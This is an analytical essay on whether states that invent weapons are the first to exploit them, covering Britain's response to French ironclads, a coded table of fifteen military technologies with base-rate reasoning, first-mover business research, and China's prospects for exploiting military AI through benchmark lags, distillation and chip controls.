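Britain also waited fourteen months to order its first seagoing ironclad after France ordered Gloire in March 1858. The Admiralty already had its own design for a wooden-hulled ironclad frigate by then, but it did not want to start an arms race and ordered nothing until Warrior in May 1859. Each ship took about 29 months from order to service.

Lambert argues that Britain "deliberately allowed the French to make the running" because its maritime industry was much stronger and it could expect to out-build France if necessary. This fits Walker's 1858 advice that Britain should leave costly new types of warship to others until it had to respond. Britain had done something similar with steam after 1851, when France launched the first fast steam-powered ship of the line (Krepinevich, The National Interest).

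The Duke of Somerset, who became First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister) in 1859, tested guns and armour while he went on building wooden battleships. He did not want many iron ships until Warrior had been to sea. In February 1861 one member of Parliament complained in a debate recorded in Hansard that Britain was "very inferior" to France in ironclads. News had just arrived that France had ordered ten more. The naval officers on the Admiralty's board warned that the French could command the Channel by the spring of 1862, and asked for ten new iron ships and the conversion of ten old sailing battleships.

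Somerset held out for another three months and rejected the old ships, which would have lasted only a few years. In May and June he ordered the conversion of five battleships that were still under construction, and in September he ordered three very large iron frigates. The first of the conversions, Royal Oak, entered service in May 1863, nearly two years before any of the ten French ships it was meant to counter, although France had ordered those ships six months before Somerset ordered the conversions.

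Britain also gained because the technology was still changing. In late 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a shot through a copy of Warrior's armour, which had seemed invulnerable. By the end of 1863 French guns were useless against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any French ship. British plate was also at least a quarter stronger than French plate. Newer ironclads soon outclassed the pioneering French ship Gloire, and her wooden hull deteriorated fairly quickly, according to the US Naval Historical Center's *Gloire (Battleship, 1860-1879)*.

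Some historians doubt that the Royal Navy planned any of this. McTavish, in *Building a Warrior*, calls its move to iron and steam "neither inevitable nor deliberately planned". Lambert's evidence partly supports McTavish. Walker regarded the ironclad as a special type of ship, not a replacement for the battleship, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, suspected that better guns might make armour useless. The builders promised Warrior for April 1860, then July, then September, and missed every date. The Admiralty also ordered two cheaper ironclads, Defence and Resistance, which were slower and less well protected than Gloire. The timber hulls used for the quick conversions were available because Somerset had kept building a type of ship that was about to become obsolete. Holding back in 1858 looks deliberate, but the navy improvised much of what followed, and Britain was rich enough to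 correct its mistakes.

Waiting also weakened Britain's diplomatic position. Lambert says the navy's relative weakness in 1859 constrained British policy during the war in Italy. The naval budget rose from £8.2 million that year to £13.3 million in 1861, although he attributes most of the extra spending to squadrons overseas and puts the cost of the ironclads at only about £1 million a year.

Waiting is a sensible policy for a state that can build faster than the leader and can see what the leader is building. Britain could do both. The French made no attempt to hide their ships, and the Admiralty obtained detailed drawings of them. The follower must also be able to defend itself until it catches up. Britain still had a large wooden fleet, and Palmerston borrowed money to fortify the dockyards, though little of the work was finished when he died in 1865. France also did not intend to fight,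 which helped a great deal. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's view that European nations' reluctance to go to war mattered as much to British success as naval supremacy did.

The policy works better for ships than for methods of fighting. More shipyards can speed up copying a hull, but they can't do much to speed up learning a new way of fighting, as Britain found with carriers. The policy would also have been reckless with the atomic bomb, because the scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared that Germany would get one first, and no fleet or fort would have protected a country that came second.

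In 1905 the Royal Navy made the opposite choice, for good reasons. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* recounts that the Japanese and Americans had been considering all-big-gun ships since 1904. Japan laid down Satsuma in 1905 with plans for twelve 12-inch guns, but it had too few barrels and fitted smaller guns in place of eight. The Americans laid down South Carolina only in December 1906, about when Dreadnought entered service. If Britain had waited, another navy would have built such a ship first, and Britain's older battleships would still have lost much of their value. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, expected later ships to introduce more new ideas, and according to the website Navy General Board he saw the design's main advantage as value for money. But Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, argues that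 the Royal Navy as an institution failed to respond effectively to the technological and strategic shifts of the period.

### A short lead needs a war

A state that has a monopoly on a weapon for only four years may never use it against the enemy it was built for. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war between the leader and its main rival is 2 per cent a year. The chance of a war during a four-year lead would then be about 8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴), and during a 33-year lead about 50 per cent. But this calculation treats war as a chance event, and a state that holds a lead can choose to start one.

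Germany's advantage of a few years was enough to defeat France because Germany was willing to use it and France had no time to learn. On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because by then other countries' rearmament would be eroding its relative strength. Germany attacked France in May 1940 and won in six weeks. Armies that had more time needed two or three years to catch up with German methods.

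The United States used its atomic lead at once against Japan, in the last days of a war it was already winning. It then held a monopoly for four years but never dropped a bomb on the Soviet Union. Brow notes that American planners meant the monopoly to offset the much larger Soviet army. Yet Communist governments took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in those years, and in June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of the bombers had been modified to carry atomic bombs.

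This was partly because the lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. That arsenal might have devastated Soviet cities but probably would not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. Truman also did not want to start a war against a recent ally. A ruler with Hitler's aims might have judged the same arsenal differently. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from going further, as its defenders say, but nobody can show what he would have done without it. The monopoly did not reverse Soviet control of Eastern Europe or prevent the Soviet bomb.

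Napoleon III tried to profit from France's lead in ironclads without a war. In Lambert's account, they were a prestige fleet, built cheaply to make Britain accept his plans for changing Europe's borders. In 1860 the French ambassador in London warned that Britain would lose its dockyards if it did not support France over the future of the Danubian Principalities, now part of Romania. The threat failed because Palmerston doubted that Napoleon wanted to fight and knew that Britain could soon end the French lead by out-building him.

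The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted through several wars, though none against the Soviet Union. F-117s bombed Baghdad in 1991 without loss, and the United States used stealth in nearly every conflict it fought afterwards. Brow sensibly points out that an advantage over a weak state is easier to gain, and lasts longer, than one over a rival with similar technical abilities. Pentagon planners in the 2010s hoped that robotics, big data and directed energy would restore an American edge over such rivals, and he asks whether they should expect that edge to last as long as the one from stealth.

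## Do inventing states really tend to lose the advantage, or do we remember the ones that did?

Inventors lose the advantage more often than they keep it, but that would be true even if inventing a weapon had no effect on who used it best. The table below covers fifteen technologies, from the needle-gun to the stealth aircraft. Thirteen of them have an identifiable inventor and first decisive user, and these were the same state in four cases. If seven powers had been equally likely to come out ahead in each case, the inventor would have done so about twice.

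### Why the overtaken inventors are the famous ones

The literature on military inventors has a selection bias, because historians tend to choose cases based on how they turned out. They write about British tanks because it is puzzling that the country that built them first used them so badly in 1940. The American atomic bomb is not puzzling in this way, so writers rarely mention it as a case of an inventor exploiting its own weapon.

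Many of the writers were warning the Pentagon against complacency in the 1990s, so they also had a reason to look for failures. Their warning may still be right, but their examples can't show how often inventing states lose the advantage.

Hundley cites three cases, the machine gun, the tank and the carrier, for his rule that someone other than the inventor often exploits a new technology first. He does not count the inventors that were first to exploit their own technology. But in the same chapter he lists weapons that gave their first user an immediate advantage in battle, including the English longbow and American stealth aircraft, which their users had developed themselves.

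Krepinevich's list of early leaders that fell behind has the same gap, though his history in The National Interest shows how long an inventor's lead could last. France failed to respond fully to the English longbow until late in the fifteenth century, more than a hundred years after Crécy. He also describes a method that another state used more fully than its inventor did. The Dutch drew up their musketeers in long lines in the 1590s so that one rank could fire while the others reloaded, but the Swedish army of Gustavus Adolphus made full use of the method in the Thirty Years' War.

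Horowitz's four innovations are a fairer set because he did not choose them based on who won. States invented three of them, and the inventor clearly lost out only with carriers. Brow chose radar, the atomic bomb and stealth because governments had invested heavily in them, but he was asking how long an advantage lasts, so he needed cases in which somebody had gained one. Neither set can show how often inventors lose, and Schmid notes that most research on the spread of military technology relies on case studies.

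### The base rate

There were about seven great powers between the world wars: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. If seven states can exploit a new weapon, and inventing it neither helps nor hinders a state, each has a one in seven chance of being the first to use it decisively. A state other than the inventor will therefore do so first about 86 per cent of the time. A historian studying this record would find that most inventors had been overtaken and might conclude that inventing a weapon is a disadvantage, although in this example it has no effect.

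It makes more sense to compare the inventor with a single rival. Suppose inventors are the first to exploit their weapons 40 per cent of the time. They still lose more often than they win. But the remaining 60 per cent is divided among six states, which gives each of them 10 per cent, so the inventor is four times as likely to succeed as any one rival. If *p* is the inventor's success rate and *n* is the number of capable states, the inventor's chance relative to an average rival is

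*p*(*n* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when invention makes no difference. A value below 1 would mean that inventors do worse than their rivals.

The result depends heavily on how many states are really competing. Only three navies built large carrier fleets before 1941, so the base rate for carriers was closer to one in three. In a race between two states it is one in two, so an inventor that won 40 per cent of such races would be doing worse than its rival.

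A second difficulty is that states differ in strength. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a review of research on companies that enter a market first, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) point out that a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that allowed it to go first, not because it went first. Similarly, a country rich enough to invent the atomic bomb could also afford the bombers to carry it. So even if inventors succeed more often than the base rate, that doesn't prove that inventing helped.

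### Fifteen technologies

Each technology in the table meets four conditions:

- It is a weapon, vehicle or sensor, which leaves out railways and methods of fighting.
- A state first issued it to its forces between 1840 and 1990.
- It made an existing type obsolete or gave armed forces an ability they had lacked.
- At least three great powers later fielded it.

The conditions for inclusion don't depend on who won with the technology, so poison gas qualifies even though it decided little. The torpedo, the helicopter and other technologies would also qualify, so the table is a sample, and choosing it still took some judgement.

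The inventor is the state where the first working version appeared. The decisive user is the first state to change the outcome of a campaign, or the balance of power, by using the technology. The last column gives the most plausible reason to code the row differently.

| Technology | Inventor | First to field it | First decisive user | Same state? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-gun | Prussia | Prussia, 1840s | Prussia, 1866 | Yes | If the category is all breech-loading rifles, the United States was earlier |
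| Seagoing ironclad | France | France, 1860 | Britain, by 1864 | No | The two fleets never fought |
| Machine gun | United States | United States, 1866 | Britain, 1879 | No | The first fully automatic gun came from London |
| Submarine | France | France, about 1900 | Germany, 1914–17 | No | Germany's campaign failed in the end, and America's in the Pacific succeeded |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain | Britain, 1906 | Britain, 1914–18 | Yes | No battle settled the matter |
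| Aeroplane | United States | France, about 1910 | France or Germany, 1914 | No | None that would change the answer |
| Poison gas | Germany | Germany, 1915 | Nobody | Not counted | Italy used it heavily in Ethiopia in 1935–36 |
| Tank | Britain | Britain, 1916 | Germany, 1940 | No | British tanks helped win at Amiens in 1918 |
| Aircraft carrier | Britain | Britain, 1917 | Japan, 1941 | No | British carrier aircraft crippled Italy's fleet in 1940 |
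| Radar | Several states | Germany and Britain, late 1930s | Britain, 1940 | Not counted | One can credit Germany or Britain with the invention |
| Guided bomb | Germany | Germany, 1943 | United States, 1972 | No | The United States invented the laser-guided kind |
| Jet fighter | Germany | Germany and Britain, 1944 | Soviet Union or United States, Korea | No | None that would change the answer |
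| Ballistic missile | Germany | Germany, 1944 | Soviet Union and United States, about 1960 | No | None that would change the answer |
| Atomic bomb | United States | United States, 1945 | United States, 1945 | Yes | Historians disagree about how far it hastened Japan's surrender |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | United States, 1983 | United States, 1991 | Yes | Iraq was a weak opponent |

The inventor was also the first decisive user in four of the thirteen countable cases, or 31 per cent. If there are seven capable states, that makes the inventor about 2.7 times as likely to come out ahead as an average rival, but if there are only three, the inventor is slightly less likely to do so, at about 0.9 times.

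In twelve of the fifteen rows, the inventor was clearly the first to field the technology. Inventors therefore rarely lose their lead between building a prototype and fielding the first units. They lose it afterwards, when armed forces must work out what the weapon is for and build enough of it. This fits Krepinevich's view that new ways of fighting and new organisations usually separate winners from losers.

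Some inventors lose for reasons that have little to do with the weapon. Three of the nine overtaken inventions are German weapons of 1943–44. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Germany had too few jets to have much effect on the Allied air forces, and its V-1 and V-2 missiles needed more powerful warheads to change the war's politics. After Germany lost the war, the victors occupied it and took away many of its engineers and designs, so any technology it had invented would have passed to others. Without these three cases, the inventors' record improves to four in ten, though one could make a similar excuse for some of the other inventors that lost.

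### How far the count moves

Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly people define a technology. Business researchers have had the same argument. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis 1993), a study of companies that were first to sell a new product, classified Xerox as a follower in photocopiers. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they regard as a separate market. Likewise, Prussia was the first to issue the needle-gun, but the United States had issued another kind of breech-loading rifle some twenty years earlier. Germany sank an Italian battleship with a guided bomb in 1943, but the United States invented the laser-guided bombs that it dropped on North Vietnam in 1972.

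A reader who settled every dispute in the inventors' favour would change six rows:

- The machine gun would become British, because Maxim built his gun in London.
- The submarine would become American, if one credits the Irish-born American engineer John Holland with the first practical boat and requires the campaign to have succeeded.
- The tank would stay British because of Amiens, and the carrier because of Taranto.
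- The guided bomb would become American.
- Radar would become British, if the Dowding system counts as the invention.

Inventors would then have won ten of fourteen cases, or 71 per cent.

Resolving the disputed cases against inventors would mean crediting the United States with inventing breech-loading rifles and Germany with inventing radar, counting Italy as the first decisive user of gas, and leaving out ironclads and big-gun battleships because no battle settled either contest. Inventors would then have succeeded in only two of thirteen cases (15 per cent), the atomic bomb and stealth. That is close to the 14 per cent expected by chance among seven equal states.

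These are extreme readings, and few historians would accept every change in either list. But with a range from 15 to 71 per cent, an author could easily produce the result they preferred without stating anything false. Adding the torpedo and the helicopter would probably lower the main figure a little, to four in fifteen, or 27 per cent. An English engineer developed the torpedo in Austria, and a German firm flew the first practical helicopter, but neither Austria nor Germany gained the most from its invention.

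### What thirteen cases can support

Even if everyone agreed on the coding, thirteen cases would be very few. If inventors' true chance of winning were one in seven, they would still win four or more of thirteen contests about 10 per cent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that they beat the base rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9 to 61 per cent. It would take about forty independent cases to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 14 per cent.

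The cases also aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval shown. Four states invented everything in the table except radar. Britain's failures with tanks and carriers happened in the same two decades, under the same tight budgets, so they count as fewer than two independent cases.

The sample rules out the view that inventors almost never benefit from their own weapons. If an inventor's chance of benefiting were only 5 per cent, four or more successes in thirteen would happen about once in 300 tries. The atomic bomb and stealth aircraft are also strong counterexamples, because each gave its inventor an advantage over every other state for years.

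### The opposite mistake in business research

Business writers made a similar mistake in the other direction. By the 1980s many researchers believed that the first company to enter a market usually came to lead it. Much of the evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies reported on their own businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail* gives the usual result as an average market share of about 30 per cent for pioneers, 19 per cent for early followers and 13 per cent for late entrants.

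Golder and Tellis found two serious faults in this evidence. The database included only businesses that had survived, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. It also let each company decide whether it had been a pioneer, and more than half said they had, sometimes several in the same market. Once people have forgotten a failed pioneer, the company that took over its market may sincerely believe it was first.

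Glazer (1985) shows how much leaving out failures matters. He followed newspapers in Iowa from 1836 to 1976. In towns where newspapers succeeded, the first paper outlasted the second, but across all towns, first and second papers lasted equally long.

To avoid these faults, Golder and Tellis used published records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including brands that had disappeared. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was much lower than earlier studies had reported. The companies that led these markets early on entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), these early leaders rarely failed, and their market share averaged almost three times that of the pioneers.

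Their categories resemble the distinction between inventing, fielding and exploiting a weapon. They distinguish the inventor, who develops the important technology, the product pioneer, who builds the first working model, and the market pioneer, who makes the first sale. In mainframe computers, the University of Pennsylvania was the product pioneer, with ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale, to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

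The early leaders' good results call for some caution, because Golder and Tellis selected these companies partly by their success. A company that already leads a growing market has survived the period in which many others fail, so it is unfair to compare it with every pioneer, including those that went bankrupt in the first year. Writers on military innovation do much the same when they compare Germany in 1940 with Britain. They choose Germany because it had already worked out how to use tanks, and they usually leave out Italy and France, which also followed Britain.

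Business pioneers also have some advantages that the inventor of a weapon lacks. Lieberman and Montgomery list four possible sources of a pioneer's advantage: technology that others can't easily copy, early control of scarce resources, customers who find it costly to switch, and products that become more valuable as more people use them. The first two have military equivalents, such as the secrets of stealth and supplies of uranium. The other two can help a company keep its customers after a rival has made something better, but an army has no comparable hold over its opponent.

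### The weapons that came to nothing

Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed military revolutions as successful ones, and gives the nuclear-powered aircraft and the electromagnetic gun as examples of failures. The US Navy cancelled its rail gun, a type of electromagnetic gun, in 2021. Lists of overtaken inventors leave out such weapons, as does the table above, which includes only technologies that at least three great powers have fielded.

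*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* adds several American examples. In the 1960s the army's leaders told Congress that the main technical problems of shooting down ballistic missiles were solved. The United States opened a single defensive site in 1975 and closed it within months because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. The Pentagon later spent years on the Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747 meant to destroy missiles just after launch. A secretary of the air force had suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The programme ended in 2011. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, explained that the plan required a fleet of these aircraft to circle slowly inside enemy airspace.

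No rival overtook the United States in any of these technologies, because there was nothing to exploit. The failures do show that later states can learn for free from experiments the inventor paid for. If Hundley is right that failures are as common as successes, the table's fifteen technologies would have about fifteen failed counterparts, and a state that backed a new technology early would have been its first decisive user only about four times in thirty. This low rate is a reason to fund many cheap experiments before committing to any one weapon, but it doesn't show that the inventor of a successful weapon is worse off than its rivals.

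### The three claims

The weak claim, that invention doesn't guarantee advantage, is plainly true. For nine of the thirteen inventors in the main count, another state was the first to use their weapon decisively. Even the reading that most favours inventors leaves four such cases.

The middle claim, that rivals often overtake the inventor, is true, but mostly because there are several other states that might come first. Comparing the inventor with its main rival is more informative, since that is usually the state a government worries about. In the table, the inventor came out ahead four times and its main rival about four times. The main rivals that came out ahead were Britain with ironclads, Germany with submarines and tanks, and Japan with carriers. In the other five cases, the first decisive user was a friendly or distant state, or one that had already defeated the inventor. Deciding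 which state was the main rival takes some judgement. For example, France around 1900 was as wary of Britain as of Germany. But we would expect an even split if invention neither helped nor hurt a state against its main rival.

The count does not support the strong claim that being first is itself a handicap. If it were, inventors should do clearly worse than the base rate, but with seven capable states they do at least as well under every coding. With two or three capable states, the record is compatible with a small handicap or none. Individual weapons may still have suffered from coming first, as Britain's early carriers did to some extent.

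The closest thing to a case for going second is Britain's response to the French ironclads, which relied on its larger shipbuilding industry.

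## How well placed is China to exploit military AI that others develop first?

China is well placed to obtain AI that others develop first, but there is much less evidence that its armed forces would use it well. Its best models trail the leading American ones by about half a year, a shorter lag than any follower managed with ironclads, dreadnoughts, atomic bombs or stealth aircraft. It also has the factories to build drones in enormous numbers. But the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a war since 1979, and China's leaders keep purging its senior commanders.

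Britain could let France build the first ironclads because British shipyards could out-build French ones. China has that kind of industrial advantage in drones and ships, but it has far less of the computing power that AI models run on.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

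Such estimates are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. The confidence interval for Kimi's score runs from about 148 to 159, which covers most of the gap between it and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Most leading Chinese firms release their best models openly, but Alibaba keeps some of its own closed, and Google and OpenAI have released open models. Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models directly and found that the Chinese ones had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

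The UK government's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One network takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up.

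UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also says the results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Tests of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, soon gave a partial answer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a test of web design coding when it came out in July, although American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. A week later, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their own tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated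 network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no defenders. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

The lag has probably grown since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the overall gap could reach nine months.

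### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them not fully public, and estimated a lag of about eight months. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro scored almost the same on well-known mathematics problems, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent.

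CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. The model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

| Comparison | Published | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability (CAISI) | May 2026 | About 8 months |
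| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests may understate a follower's lag, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that private testers may overstate the gap by using poorly hosted copies of Chinese models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple standard setups, without the software tools that developers train them to use. Given these sources of error, four to nine months is a reasonable estimate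 of the lag.

Chinese media prefer to give the AI gap with America as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Percentages of this kind mean little, because the zero point of most rating scales is arbitrary. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites one such comparison from March 2026, based on votes by users who compared two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap of under 3 per cent. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That margin is narrow, but we can't infer from it how many months China needs to catch up.

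None of these tests measures military usefulness. A model's score on mathematics or hacking doesn't show how well it would help a staff plan an operation, pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image or steer a drone while the enemy jams its signals. The tests also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once. They compare public releases, so they miss whatever either side has built but not announced.

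A model that is six months behind can still do damage. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker like this only needs a model that is ahead of the victim's defences, even if a developer in California has a better one.

### How Chinese developers keep up

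China has a strong AI industry of its own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China and more of them now stay there to work. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips. CAISI observed in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier, so China's position no longer depends on one firm.

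These developers also learn from others' scientific papers which methods work, and they can study and adapt open-weight models. Following also takes less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and K2.5 scored almost as well less than six months later. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, since OpenAI doesn't publish it.

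Distillation is the most disputed channel. A developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. Much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for an open model.

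American companies object when rivals secretly distil their models, which means training other models on their outputs. In testimony to the Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. She points out that the American companies treat this as a breach of contract because it violates their terms of service.

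Anthropic decided for itself which exchanges counted, and it competes with the firms it accused. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. But Chinese sources also provide evidence of distillation. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviews Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which describe how to distil models without the owner's consent. He concludes that Chinese researchers set out to copy the step-by-step reasoning of American models, which is the most expensive ability to build from scratch.

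The number of months distillation saves China is hard to estimate. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training, that this would normally give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover roughly half of that. Half is probably too high a share for distillation alone, because skilled researchers and published methods must also account for some of China's progress.

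The leading companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and several companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with these changes.

Theft can supply information that a model's answers don't contain. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while planning a company in China. Such documents would help engineers build a data centre, but they would still need the chips.

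### The shortage of chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have found ways round the rules. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also avoid smuggling by renting time on chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

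The American government tightened its rules on renting computing capacity in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg found that Asian data centres had spare capacity, as one would expect if Chinese customers had left. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, which could protect it from future American rules but takes engineers away from improving its models.

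The controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would also have less money for chips even if they could get them. Anthropic argues that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would profit from both measures, but the autumn's delays suggest that the controls have some effect.

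The shortage would affect some military uses much more than others. A drone that recognises a tank needs one small chip, which Chinese factories can make. Running thousands of AI agents to search intelligence reports or attack computer networks takes large data centres, and China would have less capacity for that. In a crisis, however, the government could take computing power from civilian companies and give it to the armed forces. A sixteenfold difference between two economies therefore doesn't imply an equal difference between their militaries.

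### What the PLA has done so far

The PLA decided early that AI would change war. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Chinese officers usually call it "intelligentised" warfare and see it as the stage after mechanisation and the spread of computer networks. They expect AI to sort information, advise commanders and control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces must develop uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities faster.

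Xi reorganised the military alongside the doctrine. At the end of 2015 he created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and in 2016 he replaced seven army-dominated regional commands with five joint ones. In April 2024 he dissolved the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among three new forces. Few militaries would scrap so large an organisation after eight years. This may show a willingness to correct a mistake, but the units involved have had to keep adjusting to new commanders.

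Contract records show that the PLA is buying AI widely. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, researchers at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and universities with military ties won the most contracts, but many young private firms also won some, which is a change for a military that used to buy almost everything from state-owned companies.

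The PLA also adapts models that it did not build. In 2024 researchers from institutions including its Academy of Military Science published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They built it by further training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. This took little money, and although Meta's licence forbade military use, the company could not enforce it. Chinese open-weight models have since become better than Llama, so the PLA now has less need of American ones. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

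Tenders and parades don't show what a brigade can do with its equipment. A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, and a parade, such as the one in Beijing in September 2025 that included uncrewed aircraft and submarines, shows what a factory can make. Interwar Britain had theorists, experimental units and tank exercises, but still fought badly in 1940 and 1941. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian makes a similar complaint about the wider debate on Chinese AI, where she thinks observers often mistake ambitions for achievements.

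### Is China like interwar Germany or Japan?

China has much in common with the two states that first overtook Britain in tanks and carriers, but it lacks some of their most important advantages.

| | Germany, tanks | Japan, carriers | China, military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist aims | Yes | Yes | Yes, above all over Taiwan |
| Main contingency | A war on the continent | A naval war with the United States | A war over Taiwan |
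| Industry | Stronger than Britain's or France's | Economy about a seventh the size of America's | More manufacturing than the United States, far fewer AI chips |
| Source of foreign knowledge | Books, journals and the school at Kama | British naval mission | Published research, open-weight models, distillation |
| Smaller war to learn from | Spain, 1936–39 | China, from 1937 | None since 1979 |
| Officers | Chosen from a large pool of veterans | Airmen had their own career path | Repeated purges |

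Ambition was a poor predictor of success between the wars, since Italy had plenty of it and did poorly. China's focus on a single contingency is a better sign, because all four clear successes from 1919 to 1942 came from militaries with one main enemy. The PLA plans above all for a war to take Taiwan and keep American forces away. American intelligence officials say that Xi has told it to be capable of an invasion by 2027. Its planners can therefore work on one stretch of sea for decades, as the American and Japanese navies did with the Pacific. Having one enemy does not guarantee success, though, since France also had one and prepared for the wrong attack.

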